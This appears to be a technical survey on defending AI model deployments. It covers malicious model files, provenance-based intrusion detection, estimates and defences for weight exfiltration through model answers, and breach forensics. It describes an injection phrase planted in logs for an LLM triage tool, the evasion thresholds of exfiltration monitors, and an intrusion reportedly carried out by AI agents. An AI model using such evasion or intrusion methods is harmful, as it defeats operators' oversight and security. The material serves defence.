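On a public test set of 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files, or 44%. That figure overstates the danger. Of the 37 files, 23 ran without doing harm, mostly because they only printed a message, and one had no malicious content. Four failed to run, and four were meant for Windows. The remaining five needed software that was missing from the test machine, and ModelShield detected all five after Ali and Case installed that software.

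They also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four static scanners detected between 29% and 93% of these 41. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 are all files that it had caught. A fairer check used 10,000 of the models. The static scanners together flagged 565 of them. Ali and Case confirmed eight of those as malicious, and ModelShield had detected five of the eight. Half of all scans took less than 12.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds.

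*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, a system that flags any action a harmless model would not normally perform. It uses one list of normal actions for when a model loads and another for when it answers. Models that run on the same framework, such as PyTorch, behave so similarly that each list needs only 4 to 21 entries. The normal behaviour of most software varies too much for this method to work. The researchers compiled the lists from 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each entry by hand. Adding a new framework takes an experienced analyst one or two days.

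RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks that the researchers assembled for testing, including four that used a flaw not yet public. It also flagged 23 of 77,974 models from Hugging Face as they loaded. The researchers inspected those 23 and found that all were malicious, so none was a false alarm. They did not inspect the models that RE-MOAT passed, so the number of malicious models it missed is unknown. They had also excluded about 12% of the files they collected because those needed extra software.

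Digregorio and colleagues report that RE-MOAT raised no false alarms and missed no malicious files on nearly the same test set that Ali and Case used. But they had first relabelled 21 malicious files as harmless, mostly because those files only printed a message. With the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files, or 26%. The relabelling is reasonable if the aim is to protect a computer from damage. An operator might still want to know about such a file, since somebody put code into a model to see whether it would run, and the next version may do more than print a message. On a laptop, RE-MOAT added an average of at most about 2.3 seconds of preparation and 3.2 seconds of recording to a run.

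Both systems can miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input, because they observe the model only briefly. Ali and Case capped files at 5 GB and Digregorio and colleagues at 16 GiB in their large scans, so their results may not carry over to the biggest weight files. Both systems are mainly useful for checking a model before it goes onto a server. They look for attacks on the computer, so a model that has learned to recommend the wrong dose would pass both.

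An operator who loads only safetensors files avoids most of this problem, but Digregorio and colleagues warn that flaws in the loading software can allow an attack even through formats meant to hold only data.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. For example, if a cluster generates 1 million events a day and 10 of them come from an intruder, a detector that flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day.

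True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 1 alert in 100 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, a day's alerts take 84 hours, and the analyst will soon start to skip them. Ali and Case found a similar rate when they checked the static scanners, with 8 malicious models among the 565 flagged, or 1 in 71.

One remedy is to apply the detector to fewer events. If a replica starts only 200 new processes a day, a rule that checks only those processes, with the same false-alarm rate, would produce one false alert every five days. This low volume is the practical advantage of giving a machine one job, and the operator loses it by also running experiments there.

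Another remedy is to raise an alert only when two detectors flag the same event. If both are as accurate as the one above and their errors are independent, the result is:

True alerts: 10 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 9.8

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1

Now about 10 alerts in 11 are real, at almost no cost in missed events.

The errors are rarely independent, because the same harmless event tends to trigger several detectors. During a software update, a serving process may start a shell, read a credential for the first time and contact a new address, all within a minute. If the second detector also flags 20% of the first one's false alarms, instead of 0.1%, 200 false alerts remain and fewer than 1 alert in 20 is real. Misses can coincide too, because an intruder who switches off the monitoring program on a machine disables every detector that relies on it.

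Signals from different machines are closer to independent than signals from the same machine. An example is a shell on a replica and an unusual use of that replica's credential in the cloud provider's log. The operator can also configure the detectors to expect planned updates, though an intruder who learns the schedule can attack during an update.

### Triage by a language model

Some operators now give alerts to a language model before a human sees them. The model reads each alert together with the events around it, groups the alerts that seem to belong to one attack, and ranks the groups by urgency. This could help distinguish updates from attacks, because a model can read the deployment record and recognise that a shell, a credential read and a new address all came from one planned change. Hugging Face credits such a system with first noticing the July intrusion.

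Measured results are scarce. Elastic demonstrated its own triage tool on a replay of the Hugging Face intrusion built from mock data, and reported no error rates. Ali and Case had GPT-5.5 review the system calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as harmless. It found one real case, a model that ran a small system command when loaded. It also raised false alarms, including one in which it labeled a model malicious with high confidence because the loading software had searched its folders twice. Ali and Case do not report the number of false alarms, so the value of the method remains unclear.

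The most serious risk is that the language model dismisses a real alert. If it removed 99% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones in the constructed example, the analyst would have about 10 false and 9 true alerts to read, a large improvement. But the missing true alert is probably the one that looked most like normal activity, and a patient intruder may produce only alerts of that kind. It is safer to have the model rank alerts without closing any, and to have someone check a random sample from the bottom of the list.

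An intruder can also plant messages to the language model, such as "this is an approved test, ignore it", in prompts, file names and commands that end up in the logs. The triage program should clearly mark log text as data, but language models do not reliably treat it that way, so they should not be able to delete logs or switch off rules.

A hosted model may refuse to analyze attack data. Elastic notes that safety filters on commercial models blocked the attack data that Hugging Face submitted during its investigation, and advises operators to choose and test their own model before an incident. That model should run on separate machines from the cluster it monitors, with separate administrators, because an intruder on the cluster could otherwise change the model's system prompt and have it dismiss every alert.

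## Connecting weak signs into one long intrusion

A patient intruder can make each step look like routine work and wait weeks before taking the next one. In the constructed example below, an intruder takes 36 days to get from an adapter file to the model's weights. A service token is a credential that a program uses to identify itself to the rest of the cluster. A container is an isolated package of a program and its files, which the cluster manager can start on any machine. Machine B is in the same cluster as the replicas, and engineers use it to test models.

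| No. | Time | Event | Innocent explanation | Tactic, if hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 April, 10:02 | The deployment tool writes an adapter file to shared storage | Deployments happen every week | Initial access |
| 2 | 3 April, 10:05 | The serving process on replica 2 loads the adapter | It loads adapters at every restart | Execution |
| 3 | 3 April, 10:05 | The serving process starts a Python helper | It uses helpers to prepare text | Execution |
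| 4 | 3 April, 10:06 | The helper reads replica 2's service token | Some helpers report to the cluster manager | Credential access |
| 5 | 3 April, 23:00 | A health check starts a shell on replica 2 | It does so every night | None |
| 6 | 21 April, 14:30 | The helper asks the cluster manager what the token permits | Deployment scripts ask too | Discovery |
| 7 | 9 May, 01:10 | The helper uses the token to start a container on machine B | Replicas may start test jobs there | Lateral movement |
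| 8 | 9 May, 01:12 | The container uses the token to read 40 GB from the weight store | Test jobs load whole models | Collection |
| 9 | 9 May, 02:00 | The backup program reads the weight store | It does so every night | None |
| 10 | 12 May, 09:00 | Replica 5 loads the same adapter | It has just restarted | Execution |

An analyst who judges these events one at a time would probably dismiss all ten. A rule for first-time credential reads would flag event 4, but the analyst would see a deployment four minutes earlier and close the alert. The shell and the backup look at least as suspicious as anything the intruder did, but both are innocent. A rule that combines alerts from one machine within an hour would cover the first four events but miss what happened on machine B five weeks later.

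These events are suspicious because they form a path from the adapter through the serving process, the helper, the token and the container on machine B to the weight store. Each step has an innocent explanation, but there is no obvious reason why loading a new adapter would cause another machine to read the weights. An engineer's experiment could leave a similar trail, so the path justifies an investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

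### Sorting events into stages

The tactics in the last column come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A tactic is the intruder's goal at that point, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as reading a credential left unprotected in a file. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems.

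Elastic mapped the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to eight techniques and sub-techniques from ATT&CK and three from ATLAS. One of the three, unsecured credentials, was also on the ATT&CK list. The other two describe an attack through the AI supply chain, in this case through a dataset. So the entry point was specific to AI, but most of what followed would have been familiar to any investigator.

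The catalogues help analysts decide where to look next. If an analyst suspects that event 4 was credential theft, they next need to find out how the helper came to run and where the token was used afterwards. But intruders skip stages and go back to earlier ones, so an intrusion may not follow the order in which ATT&CK lists them. Two events in successive stages may also be unrelated, so the analyst needs evidence that one led to the other before connecting them.

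### Building and tracing the graph

A provenance graph built from the operating system's audit log can supply this evidence. The log records when a program starts another program, opens a file or connects to a network. *ProHunter* (2026), which describes a system for finding APTs, represents each event by its subject, operation, object and time, so event 4 becomes (helper, read, service token, 3 April 10:06).

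The detection software then turns programs, files and network connections into nodes and events into edges between them. Two events that involve the same file share a node, which is how the graph connects replica 2 with replica 5. The software also removes repeated edges, since a process that reads one file in 10,000 pieces needs only one edge. The graphs are still large, and one widely used test recording takes up 276 GB once loaded into a database.

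Next, the software scores the events or nodes to find unusual ones, and the analyst traces the graph from an alert in both directions. If the alert is event 8, the analyst traces backward by following the flow of information to earlier events. The container used a token that the helper had read, the serving process had started the helper after loading the adapter, and the deployment tool had written the adapter. The adapter is therefore the likely entry point, and the analyst has to find out who gave it to the deployment tool. The trace leaves out the health check and the backup because nothing passed from either of them to the container.

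Tracing forward from the adapter leads to the container again and also to replica 5, where nothing suspicious has happened yet. The operator can take that replica out of service before the intruder uses it.

A forward trace can also become too large to be useful. After loading the adapter, the serving process may answer a million requests, and the graph would mark every answer as affected even if the adapter changed none of them. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) describes this "dependence explosion" as a recurring problem with long-running processes. A model server's main program is one such process. Dividing its history by request identifier might help if the process keeps requests separate in its logs.

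All of this depends on the audit log. *APT-MCL* (2026), which presents another detector, assumes that attackers cannot compromise the core of the operating system or the audit program. An intruder who gains full control of a machine can do so, so the audit log needs to be stored separately, like the operator's other logs.

### How detectors find the unusual part

*Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) argued that provenance was ideal for detecting intrusions because it covers the whole system, whatever method the attacker uses. HOLMES, an influential system from 2019, matched events against rules for known attack techniques and connected the matches through the flow of information. Its alerts were fairly easy to interpret, but as *OCR-APT* (2025) points out, it had the usual weakness of signature-based detection, which can miss attacks that no rule describes.

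UNICORN, published in 2020, learned normal behaviour instead. It condensed a long-running graph into summaries and flagged those that differed from normal ones. This suits slow attacks, because a summary can cover a long history. But an analyst who sees an unusual summary learns only that something is wrong somewhere in a large graph.

*Kairos* (2023) narrows the search by scoring each event as it arrives. The score reflects how far the recent behaviour of the program and file involved departs from what the system learned during a harmless period. *Kairos* then joins the most unusual events into a small graph of the suspected attack.

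Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *ORTHRUS*, aimed to reduce the work further. Their system trains a neural network to predict the operation on an edge from the two nodes it connects and their recent activity. If the network gave probability p to the operation that actually took place, a standard way to score the event is

score = −ln p

In a constructed example, the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to a serving process reading a weight file and 0.05 to the helper reading the token. The first event scores 0.02 and the second scores 3.0. Each node's score is the highest score among its edges. The detector flags a node if its score is higher than every score in a separate harmless period, called the validation period. Orthrus then sorts the flagged nodes into two groups, keeps the more suspicious group and traces the graph from those nodes.

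The length of the validation period largely determines the number of false alarms. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, show that if normal behaviour doesn't change, the expected number is

N_test / (N_val + 1)

where N_val is the number of harmless nodes in the validation period and N_test is the number that the detector checks afterwards. In a constructed cluster with 100,000 nodes in the validation period and 3 million in the following month, the operator should expect about 30 false alarms. In one experiment, Moon and colleagues used less validation data and left the trained model unchanged, and the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

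### Why the published scores are too high

Most tests use recordings of exercises organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a team attacked monitored computers. The results depend heavily on which nodes the researchers count as malicious. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) reports that a manual analysis found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per recording, whereas earlier work had labelled thousands. One earlier method labelled everything within two steps of a malicious node as malicious, including harmless programs that had used the same file.

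A similar rule can hide false alarms. ThreaTrace, an older detector, raised 994 alarms on CADETS, a DARPA recording. Its scoring method gives credit for malicious nodes near an alarm and ignores false alarms near malicious nodes, which produced a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 93.8%. Moon and colleagues found that only seven of the 994 alarms, or 0.7%, pointed to a node on ThreaTrace's own list of malicious nodes.

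Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework and concluded that none was ready for practical use. They identified nine shortcomings. For example, researchers had tuned their own systems but not the ones they compared them with, some had trained parts of a system on the test data, and few had tried a much simpler design. The paper's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) also warns that retraining the same system can give significantly different results.

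Velox is a simple alternative to the elaborate graph models that the field had spent years developing. It uses only names, such as file paths, commands and network addresses. A small neural network predicts the operation on each edge of the graph from the names at its two ends. Velox matched or beat the complex systems on five of seven DARPA recordings and ran faster.

Moon and colleagues then found that the released code for both Velox and Orthrus used the attack labels in the test data to choose which saved version of the model to report. Without this advantage, attack detection precision on a recording called THEIA fell from 0.755 to 0.423 for Velox and from 0.565 to 0.274 for Orthrus. This measure is 1 if a detector finds every attack without false alarms. A programming error had also given Velox information about how many connections each node had, so the original result doesn't show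 that names alone are enough. The corrected Velox still did better than Orthrus on THEIA but worse on CADETS. The corrected results therefore support the case against unnecessary complexity more than they support the original high scores.

A more useful measure for an analyst is how many nodes they would have to read, from the highest score down, to find at least one malicious node from every attack. These figures are Moon and colleagues' averages over repeated training runs on three recordings from the same DARPA exercise.

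| Detector | CADETS | THEIA | CLEARSCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 8,804 | 1,600 | 46 |
| Orthrus | 1,228 | 15,377 | 15 |
| Velox, corrected | 1,174 | 443 | 47 |
| NodLink | 2,331 | 149,215 | 2,519 |

An analyst spending one minute per node would need about 20 hours to check Velox's results on CADETS. No detector in the table is best on all three recordings, and some of the figures depend on how the software orders nodes with equal scores. OCR-APT, which uses a language model to write an account of the attack, needed only 13 nodes on CADETS and 52 on THEIA. However, it used information about the attacks to set its thresholds, and it needed 20,854 nodes on CLEARSCOPE.

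Guerra and colleagues tested a detector even simpler than Velox. It lists every program name and path seen in training and flags any process not on the list. On four DARPA recordings, it had the best F1 score at the thresholds they used. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack processes found. On THEIA, 17.7% of the list's alarms were correct, compared with 60.5% for their own neural network, which found fewer of the attack processes. They used THEIA's final stretch and different labels from Moon and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

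The same tests show that a detector can flag an attack without revealing its extent. On CADETS, about 88% of Velox's alarms were correct, but it found less than 1% of the attack processes, so an analyst would still have to trace the rest.

An intruder can evade the list by using familiar programs. The intrusion in the constructed example uses Python and a standard test container, so the list would probably miss all of it. The DARPA recordings may make such simple methods look better than they are. Bilot and Pasquier cite research that found artificial background activity and unusually conspicuous attacks in the recordings.

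For now, tracing recorded events from a confirmed alert is probably more useful to an operator than scoring, because scoring relies on a model of normal behaviour that may not suit the operator's machines.

### What changes on a GPU cluster

None of the evaluations above used recordings from a model server, so nobody can infer from the DARPA results how many false alarms a detector would raise on one. The closest work is on scanners such as ModelShield, which watch a single model file for only seconds on a test machine.

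Containers are one reason to expect different results. A cluster may start thousands of them a day, each with a new name and new file paths, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar names would flag them all. The software should instead identify a container by the hash of the package it came from. Containers also delete their local files and logs when they stop. If the container on machine B ran for ten minutes and kept its log locally, event 8 would survive only in the weight store's log.

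Large reads of weight files are also normal on a GPU cluster. If ten replicas each load a 400 GB model after an update, they read 4 TB within minutes, and the intruder's 40 GB is 1% of that. Volume is therefore weak evidence, although the path to the program that read the files may still be unusual. Some clusters also let network cards copy data directly between the memories of two machines. Individual transfers bypass the operating system, so an audit log that relies on system calls will miss them.

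The hardest part is following the intruder from one machine to another. Moon and colleagues exclude connections between machines from their study. *Commander* (Liu, Bao and Hagenmeyer, 2025) presents a detector for attacks that cross machines, but it was developed with industrial organisations in mind. Elastic recommends combining records of file reads on each machine with the cluster manager's log of permission checks, token requests and new containers, and with the cloud provider's log of credential use.

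These logs can be linked only if they identify the same credential. Replica 2's log records that the helper read a token file, and the cluster manager's log records which account started the container. If each replica has its own account, investigators can trace the container back to replica 2, but if all ten share one account, the token could have come from any of them.

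## Detecting that model weights are being copied out

When the intruder's container on machine B read 40 GB from the weight store, the data was still inside the operator's network. To complete the theft, the intruder has to send it out, and the model's size makes that easier to detect. Unlike a stolen password, which fits in one short message, the weights of a large model run to terabytes. Sending them quickly causes a conspicuous surge of traffic, while sending them slowly gives the operator's detectors more chances to catch the transfer.

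A model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 3.6 TB. An intruder could copy it out in 48 minutes over an unrestricted link of 10 gigabits per second. An analyst checking network records the next morning would find the surge in traffic too late to stop the copying. An intruder who can send data only inside the model's normal answers would need far longer.

### How long a theft takes

Brown and colleagues offer a simple way to estimate the time. Their thief, who smuggles the weights out inside ordinary answers, holds many customer accounts to receive them. The theft takes T days, where

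T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

and the chance that it finishes before anyone detects it is

(1 − p)^T

| Symbol | Meaning | Brown and colleagues' input |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the model in bits | 2.88 × 10¹³ |
| c | Size of the stolen copy as a fraction of the original | 1/32 if compressed (1 if not) |
| E | Bits that each user receives per day | 240,000 for ten pages of text |
| N | Accounts that the thief uses per day | Up to 200,000 |
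| s | Share of the output that can carry stolen data | Up to 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.001, or 0.1% |

These are order-of-magnitude guesses for a model like GPT-4. N is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, because Brown and colleagues expect an operator to easily notice a larger share of fake accounts.

If users receive only text, the thief gets 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day. At that rate, a full copy takes 6,000 days (more than 16 years), and a copy compressed to 1/32 of the size takes about 188 days. The table applies the formula to the other kinds of service considered. Its last two columns give the thief's chance of stealing a compressed copy.

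| What users receive each day | Full copy | Compressed copy | Success if p = 0.1% | Success if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 83% | 15% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 99.6% | 96% |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | Over 99% | Over 99% |

One image per user per day speeds up the theft more than the compression does. It also means that better detection barely helps. Raising p, the daily chance of detection, from 0.1% to 1% cuts the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 83% to 15% when the theft takes 188 days, but only from 99.6% to 96% when it takes less than four.

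For small values of p, the thief's chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by T. Making the theft ten times slower therefore helps the operator as much as making detection ten times more likely. If the operator blocked most of the fake accounts and left the thief with 20,000, stealing the compressed copy would take 1,875 days, and the thief's chance of success would be 15% even at p = 0.1%.

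Brown and colleagues assume the value of p, the daily chance of detection. A value of 0.1% is pessimistic because it implies that half of all intruders would go undetected for at least 690 days or so. Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage corresponds to a daily rate of about 0.57%, which would give the 188-day theft a 34% chance of finishing undetected. The true rate is probably lower, because the median covers only discovered intrusions.

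The formula also keeps p fixed however active the thief is, but a thief who uses ten times as many accounts is easier to notice. If p rose in proportion to the number of accounts, finishing the theft in 19 days instead of 188 would not improve the thief's 83% chance of success. The formula also ignores the computing needed to compress the weights on the compromised servers, which might show up as GPU use without matching requests.

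The figure of 1/32 is also uncertain. Brown and colleagues tested whether models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters still worked after compression, but these are hundreds of times smaller than the model in the example. When the smaller one was compressed to about 1/32 of its original size, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives about 25%, fell from 56.5% to 48.4%. The larger one's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to only about a tenth of its size, though with much less retraining to repair the copy. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test the model's answers. The match was very good, which suggests that large models may be easier to compress. Even so, a thief who copied a frontier model compressed to 1/32 of its size might end up with a noticeably worse model.

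### Limiting and inspecting what leaves

These numbers hold only if the thief has no faster way to get the weights out, so the first defence is a cap on outbound data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, explains that a cap is attractive because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The operator therefore doesn't need to foresee the attack to set a cap.

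Suppose an operator answers 5 million requests a day with 1 KB of text each, or 5 GB in total, and caps egress at 6 GB a day. A thief who uses only the spare gigabyte needs 3,600 days to copy the full 3.6 TB of weights, or about 113 days for a copy 1/32 that size. The operator could detect the theft much sooner by comparing the gateway's record, which shows 5 GB of answers a day, with the network's record, which shows 6 GB leaving. The cap has to cover all replicas together, because each one holds the same weights.

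A cap on outgoing data helps a very large service less. In Brown and colleagues' calculation, 100 million users receive a total of 3 TB of text a day, so a cap high enough to serve them would also let the whole model out in little more than a day. The small share of answers that go to the thief's accounts is what slows the theft in this calculation.

The operator can lower the cap by compressing answers before sending them, a suggestion that Brown and colleagues credit to Ryan Greenblatt. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that this favours the defender because text generally compresses better than weights, though Brown and colleagues' results show that the advantage is smaller if the thief accepts a damaged copy. The paper also suggests stricter caps for more capable models, with the most capable sending only a few bits to a weaker model, which would write the full answer.

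Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data at the boundary of the area that holds the weights, so that the cap still works if other defences fail. They would base the cap on the model's size and the expected attacker. To leave enough of it for customer traffic, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from responses before they cross the boundary.

In May 2025, Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls among its protections for model weights. According to a passage quoted on the site AI for Less Suffering, the company expected to reach limits low enough to make it "very difficult" to steal the weights before being detected, even for someone who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The wording implies that the limits were not yet that low.

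Transfers between internal servers also need limits. Many services pass a language model's text to separate software that makes the images or voice. If both run on machines with fast connections between them, a thief can move the weights to the media server and send them out with its files, which are much larger than text. Brown and colleagues recommend separating the two so that the link out of the language model's server carries only text. They calculate that a theft could then still take 188 days, as it would for a text-only service, instead of 3.7 days for a service that outputs text and images. This separation would not help if a single model produces the images or sound itself.

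Inspecting message formats stops the remaining easy ways to copy weights out. A model server sends only a few kinds of message, so simple software can block anything else, such as a file transfer or an answer that no request preceded. The thief must then hide the data in well-formed answers to requests. Format inspection can't detect data hidden in the words of an answer, and load on a model server varies so much that a slow theft may not cause a noticeable rise in volume either.

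These limits protect only the places where the operator applies them, so a copy of the weights on a backup server or an engineer's test machine needs the same limits. Encrypting the backup helps, but the decryption key is so small that no limit on volume will stop an attacker from copying it out.

### Recomputing answers

An operator who has closed the other routes can still check the model's answers for signs that weights are leaving through them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this. The gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version, the code version and the seed that fixed the random choices. A separate verification server then picks some of these records at random and checks them by recomputation on a trusted copy of the model.

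The verification server reads the recorded prompt and answer in a single pass, because regenerating the answer would not reliably reproduce it exactly. At each position, the server works out which token the model should have chosen given the seed and the text so far. Reading also uses the hardware more efficiently. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that utilization is three to five times lower when a model generates text than when it reads.

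Rounding differences will make some honestly generated tokens differ from the recomputed ones. The method therefore scores each token by how plausibly this noise could have produced it, as *DiFR* does, and then sorts the tokens into three classes. A token is safe if noise could plausibly explain it. If noise is an unlikely explanation, the token is suspicious when it is among the model's top few choices and dangerous when it is not.

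Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that any thief could send without producing a dangerous token, but did not stage a theft. If the verifier would accept only one token at some position, the thief can send nothing there, and if it would accept two, the thief can send at most one bit. They did this calculation for four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel, while the verifier wrongly classified fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous.

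They describe this as a slowdown of more than 200 times compared with a thief who could use the whole channel, so a two-day theft would take over a year. Brown and colleagues already assume that only a tenth of the output can carry stolen data. Lowering s from 0.1 to 0.005 in their formula would make the theft 20 times slower, increasing its duration from 188 days to 3,750. At p = 0.1%, the thief's chance of success would fall from 83% to about 2%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers count bits differently.

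The verifier needs to check only a sample of the model's answers. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, 460 randomly chosen answers include at least one of them with 99% probability, and 12,460 include at least 100. The thief must not be able to predict which answers will be checked, or they will hide the data in the others.

The method also depends on a complete log, an uncompromised verification server and seeds that the intruder cannot choose. An intruder who picks the seeds can send information through that choice, and the answers will look almost normal. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the intruder doesn't send data another way, such as by varying the delay between tokens. Their tests used ordinary generation, but many services speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large one. On those services, the verifier would have to reproduce the drafting process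 too.

### From odd tokens to an alarm

A false-positive rate of 0.01% per token can still produce many false positives. If the operator in the constructed example checks 1% of its 5 million daily answers, at 250 tokens each, the verifier examines 12.5 million tokens and may wrongly flag 1,250 of them as dangerous every day. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how an operator should combine the scores of many tokens into an alarm.

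In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, on four open models using series of 250 answers. The rule raised an alarm in 98% to 100% of the harmless series. It also missed every theft by a thief who did not know the seed, because that thief's tokens were only suspicious, not dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues, whose paper Warr also co-wrote, never proposed this rule, but the test shows that dangerous tokens alone are a poor reason to shut down a server.

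The operator could tolerate more false alarms if it responded to flags less severely. Rinberg and colleagues mention that it could hold back a flagged answer and have the model generate it again, so a wrongly flagged customer would only wait a little longer.

The better alarm that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose adds up weak evidence over many answers. Counting the answers that contain a mismatch is not enough, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. Honest mismatches mostly occur where two tokens are nearly tied, so their monitor looks for mismatches where the gap between the top two was wide. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

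1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how much each answer counts. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers.

In a constructed example with q = 0.1 and λ = 4, an answer with a wide-gap mismatch multiplies the score by 4.6, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.6. If one honest answer in ten has a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so honest traffic does not raise the score on average. If a theft raises the share of answers with a mismatch to one in two, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 answers.

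The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that level, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for a bad estimate of q adds another 0.5%, so honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of ever causing an alarm. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a wide gap.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. In every series, it caught the thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can stay closer to normal noise by sending less. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this thief every time at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught this thief within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

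At that undetected rate, a thief with Brown and colleagues' 200,000 text accounts would still need about 60 years to copy their 1.8-trillion-parameter model, compressed to 1/32 of its size. Copying a 30-billion-parameter model the same way would take about a year. Copying a 256-bit decryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. The monitor therefore protects the weights of the largest models well, those of smaller models less well, and keys very little.

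The 1% limit holds only if the operator estimated q while the server was uncompromised, and the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts have not changed since. An operator who starts the monitor after an intruder has arrived may record the theft as normal behaviour.

### Theft and imitation

A competitor can also try to copy what a model does without breaching its servers or taking its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions through its public interface and trains a separate model on the answers. Brown and colleagues, citing work from 2023 and 2024, write that models made this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. They also cite researchers who recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface, so querying a model can sometimes reveal some of its weights.

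| Evidence | Theft of weights | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight store | Unusual reads, unless the thief copied the weights from memory | None |
| Outgoing traffic | Extra data, or altered answers | Ordinary answers, perhaps in large numbers |
| Gateway | Perhaps many linked accounts | Many systematic questions, perhaps from linked accounts |
| Recomputed answers | Too many mismatches if answers carry the data | Normal |

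Egress caps do little to stop someone from training an imitation of the model on its answers. A million answers of 2 KB each come to 2 GB, less than a thousandth of the 3.6 TB model, and the operator meant to send all of them. Rinberg and colleagues recommend other measures, such as limiting the number and variety of each user's requests and revealing less about the model's probabilities.

Imitating a model from its answers and smuggling its weights out through them can look alike at the gateway, because both may use thousands of linked accounts. Recomputing the answers with the approved model helps to tell them apart. If the answers sent to those accounts match the approved model as closely as everyone else's do, the accounts are more likely to belong to an imitator than to someone smuggling out weights. An investigator would still need to check the weight store and network records for theft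 by another route.

A news search found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim may not notice the theft or may keep it quiet. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but mentions no stolen frontier weights. If a stolen copy is found, a forensic watermark in its weights could show which server it came from and when.

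## Reconstructing a breach after it is found

Wiping a breached model server and restoring it from a backup before investigating would destroy much of the evidence. Investigators normally start by saving the evidence that will disappear soonest. They then copy the logs, contain the intruder, build a single timeline, list every credential and file the intruder touched, and test that list. The steps overlap in practice, because an operator may have to stop an intruder before anyone has copied everything.

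The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented example, with published accounts from Hugging Face, from the company whose AI agents broke in, and from several outside groups.

### What to save first

Investigators usually capture memory first, because cutting the power erases it. Memory may hold programs that the intruder never wrote to disk, the keys they were using, and the running copy of the model, which investigators can sometimes recover and compare with the approved one. Containers and their local files can also disappear at any moment, because a cluster manager may automatically replace a misbehaving container. Stolen tokens expire, and while a token still works, the operator can check exactly what it permits, which is harder to establish from records afterwards. Threat-intelligence researchers writing in SC Media recovered a cloud credential from the Hugging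 Face intrusion, and it was valid for only about six hours.

Logs outlast memory, but often disappear sooner than people expect. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes asking companies for logs and hearing three days later that they couldn't find them or had never kept them. In her experience, firewall records of outbound connections are likely to disappear first. She was discussing employees using AI services without permission, but the same records on a model server would help show whether the weights had left the network.

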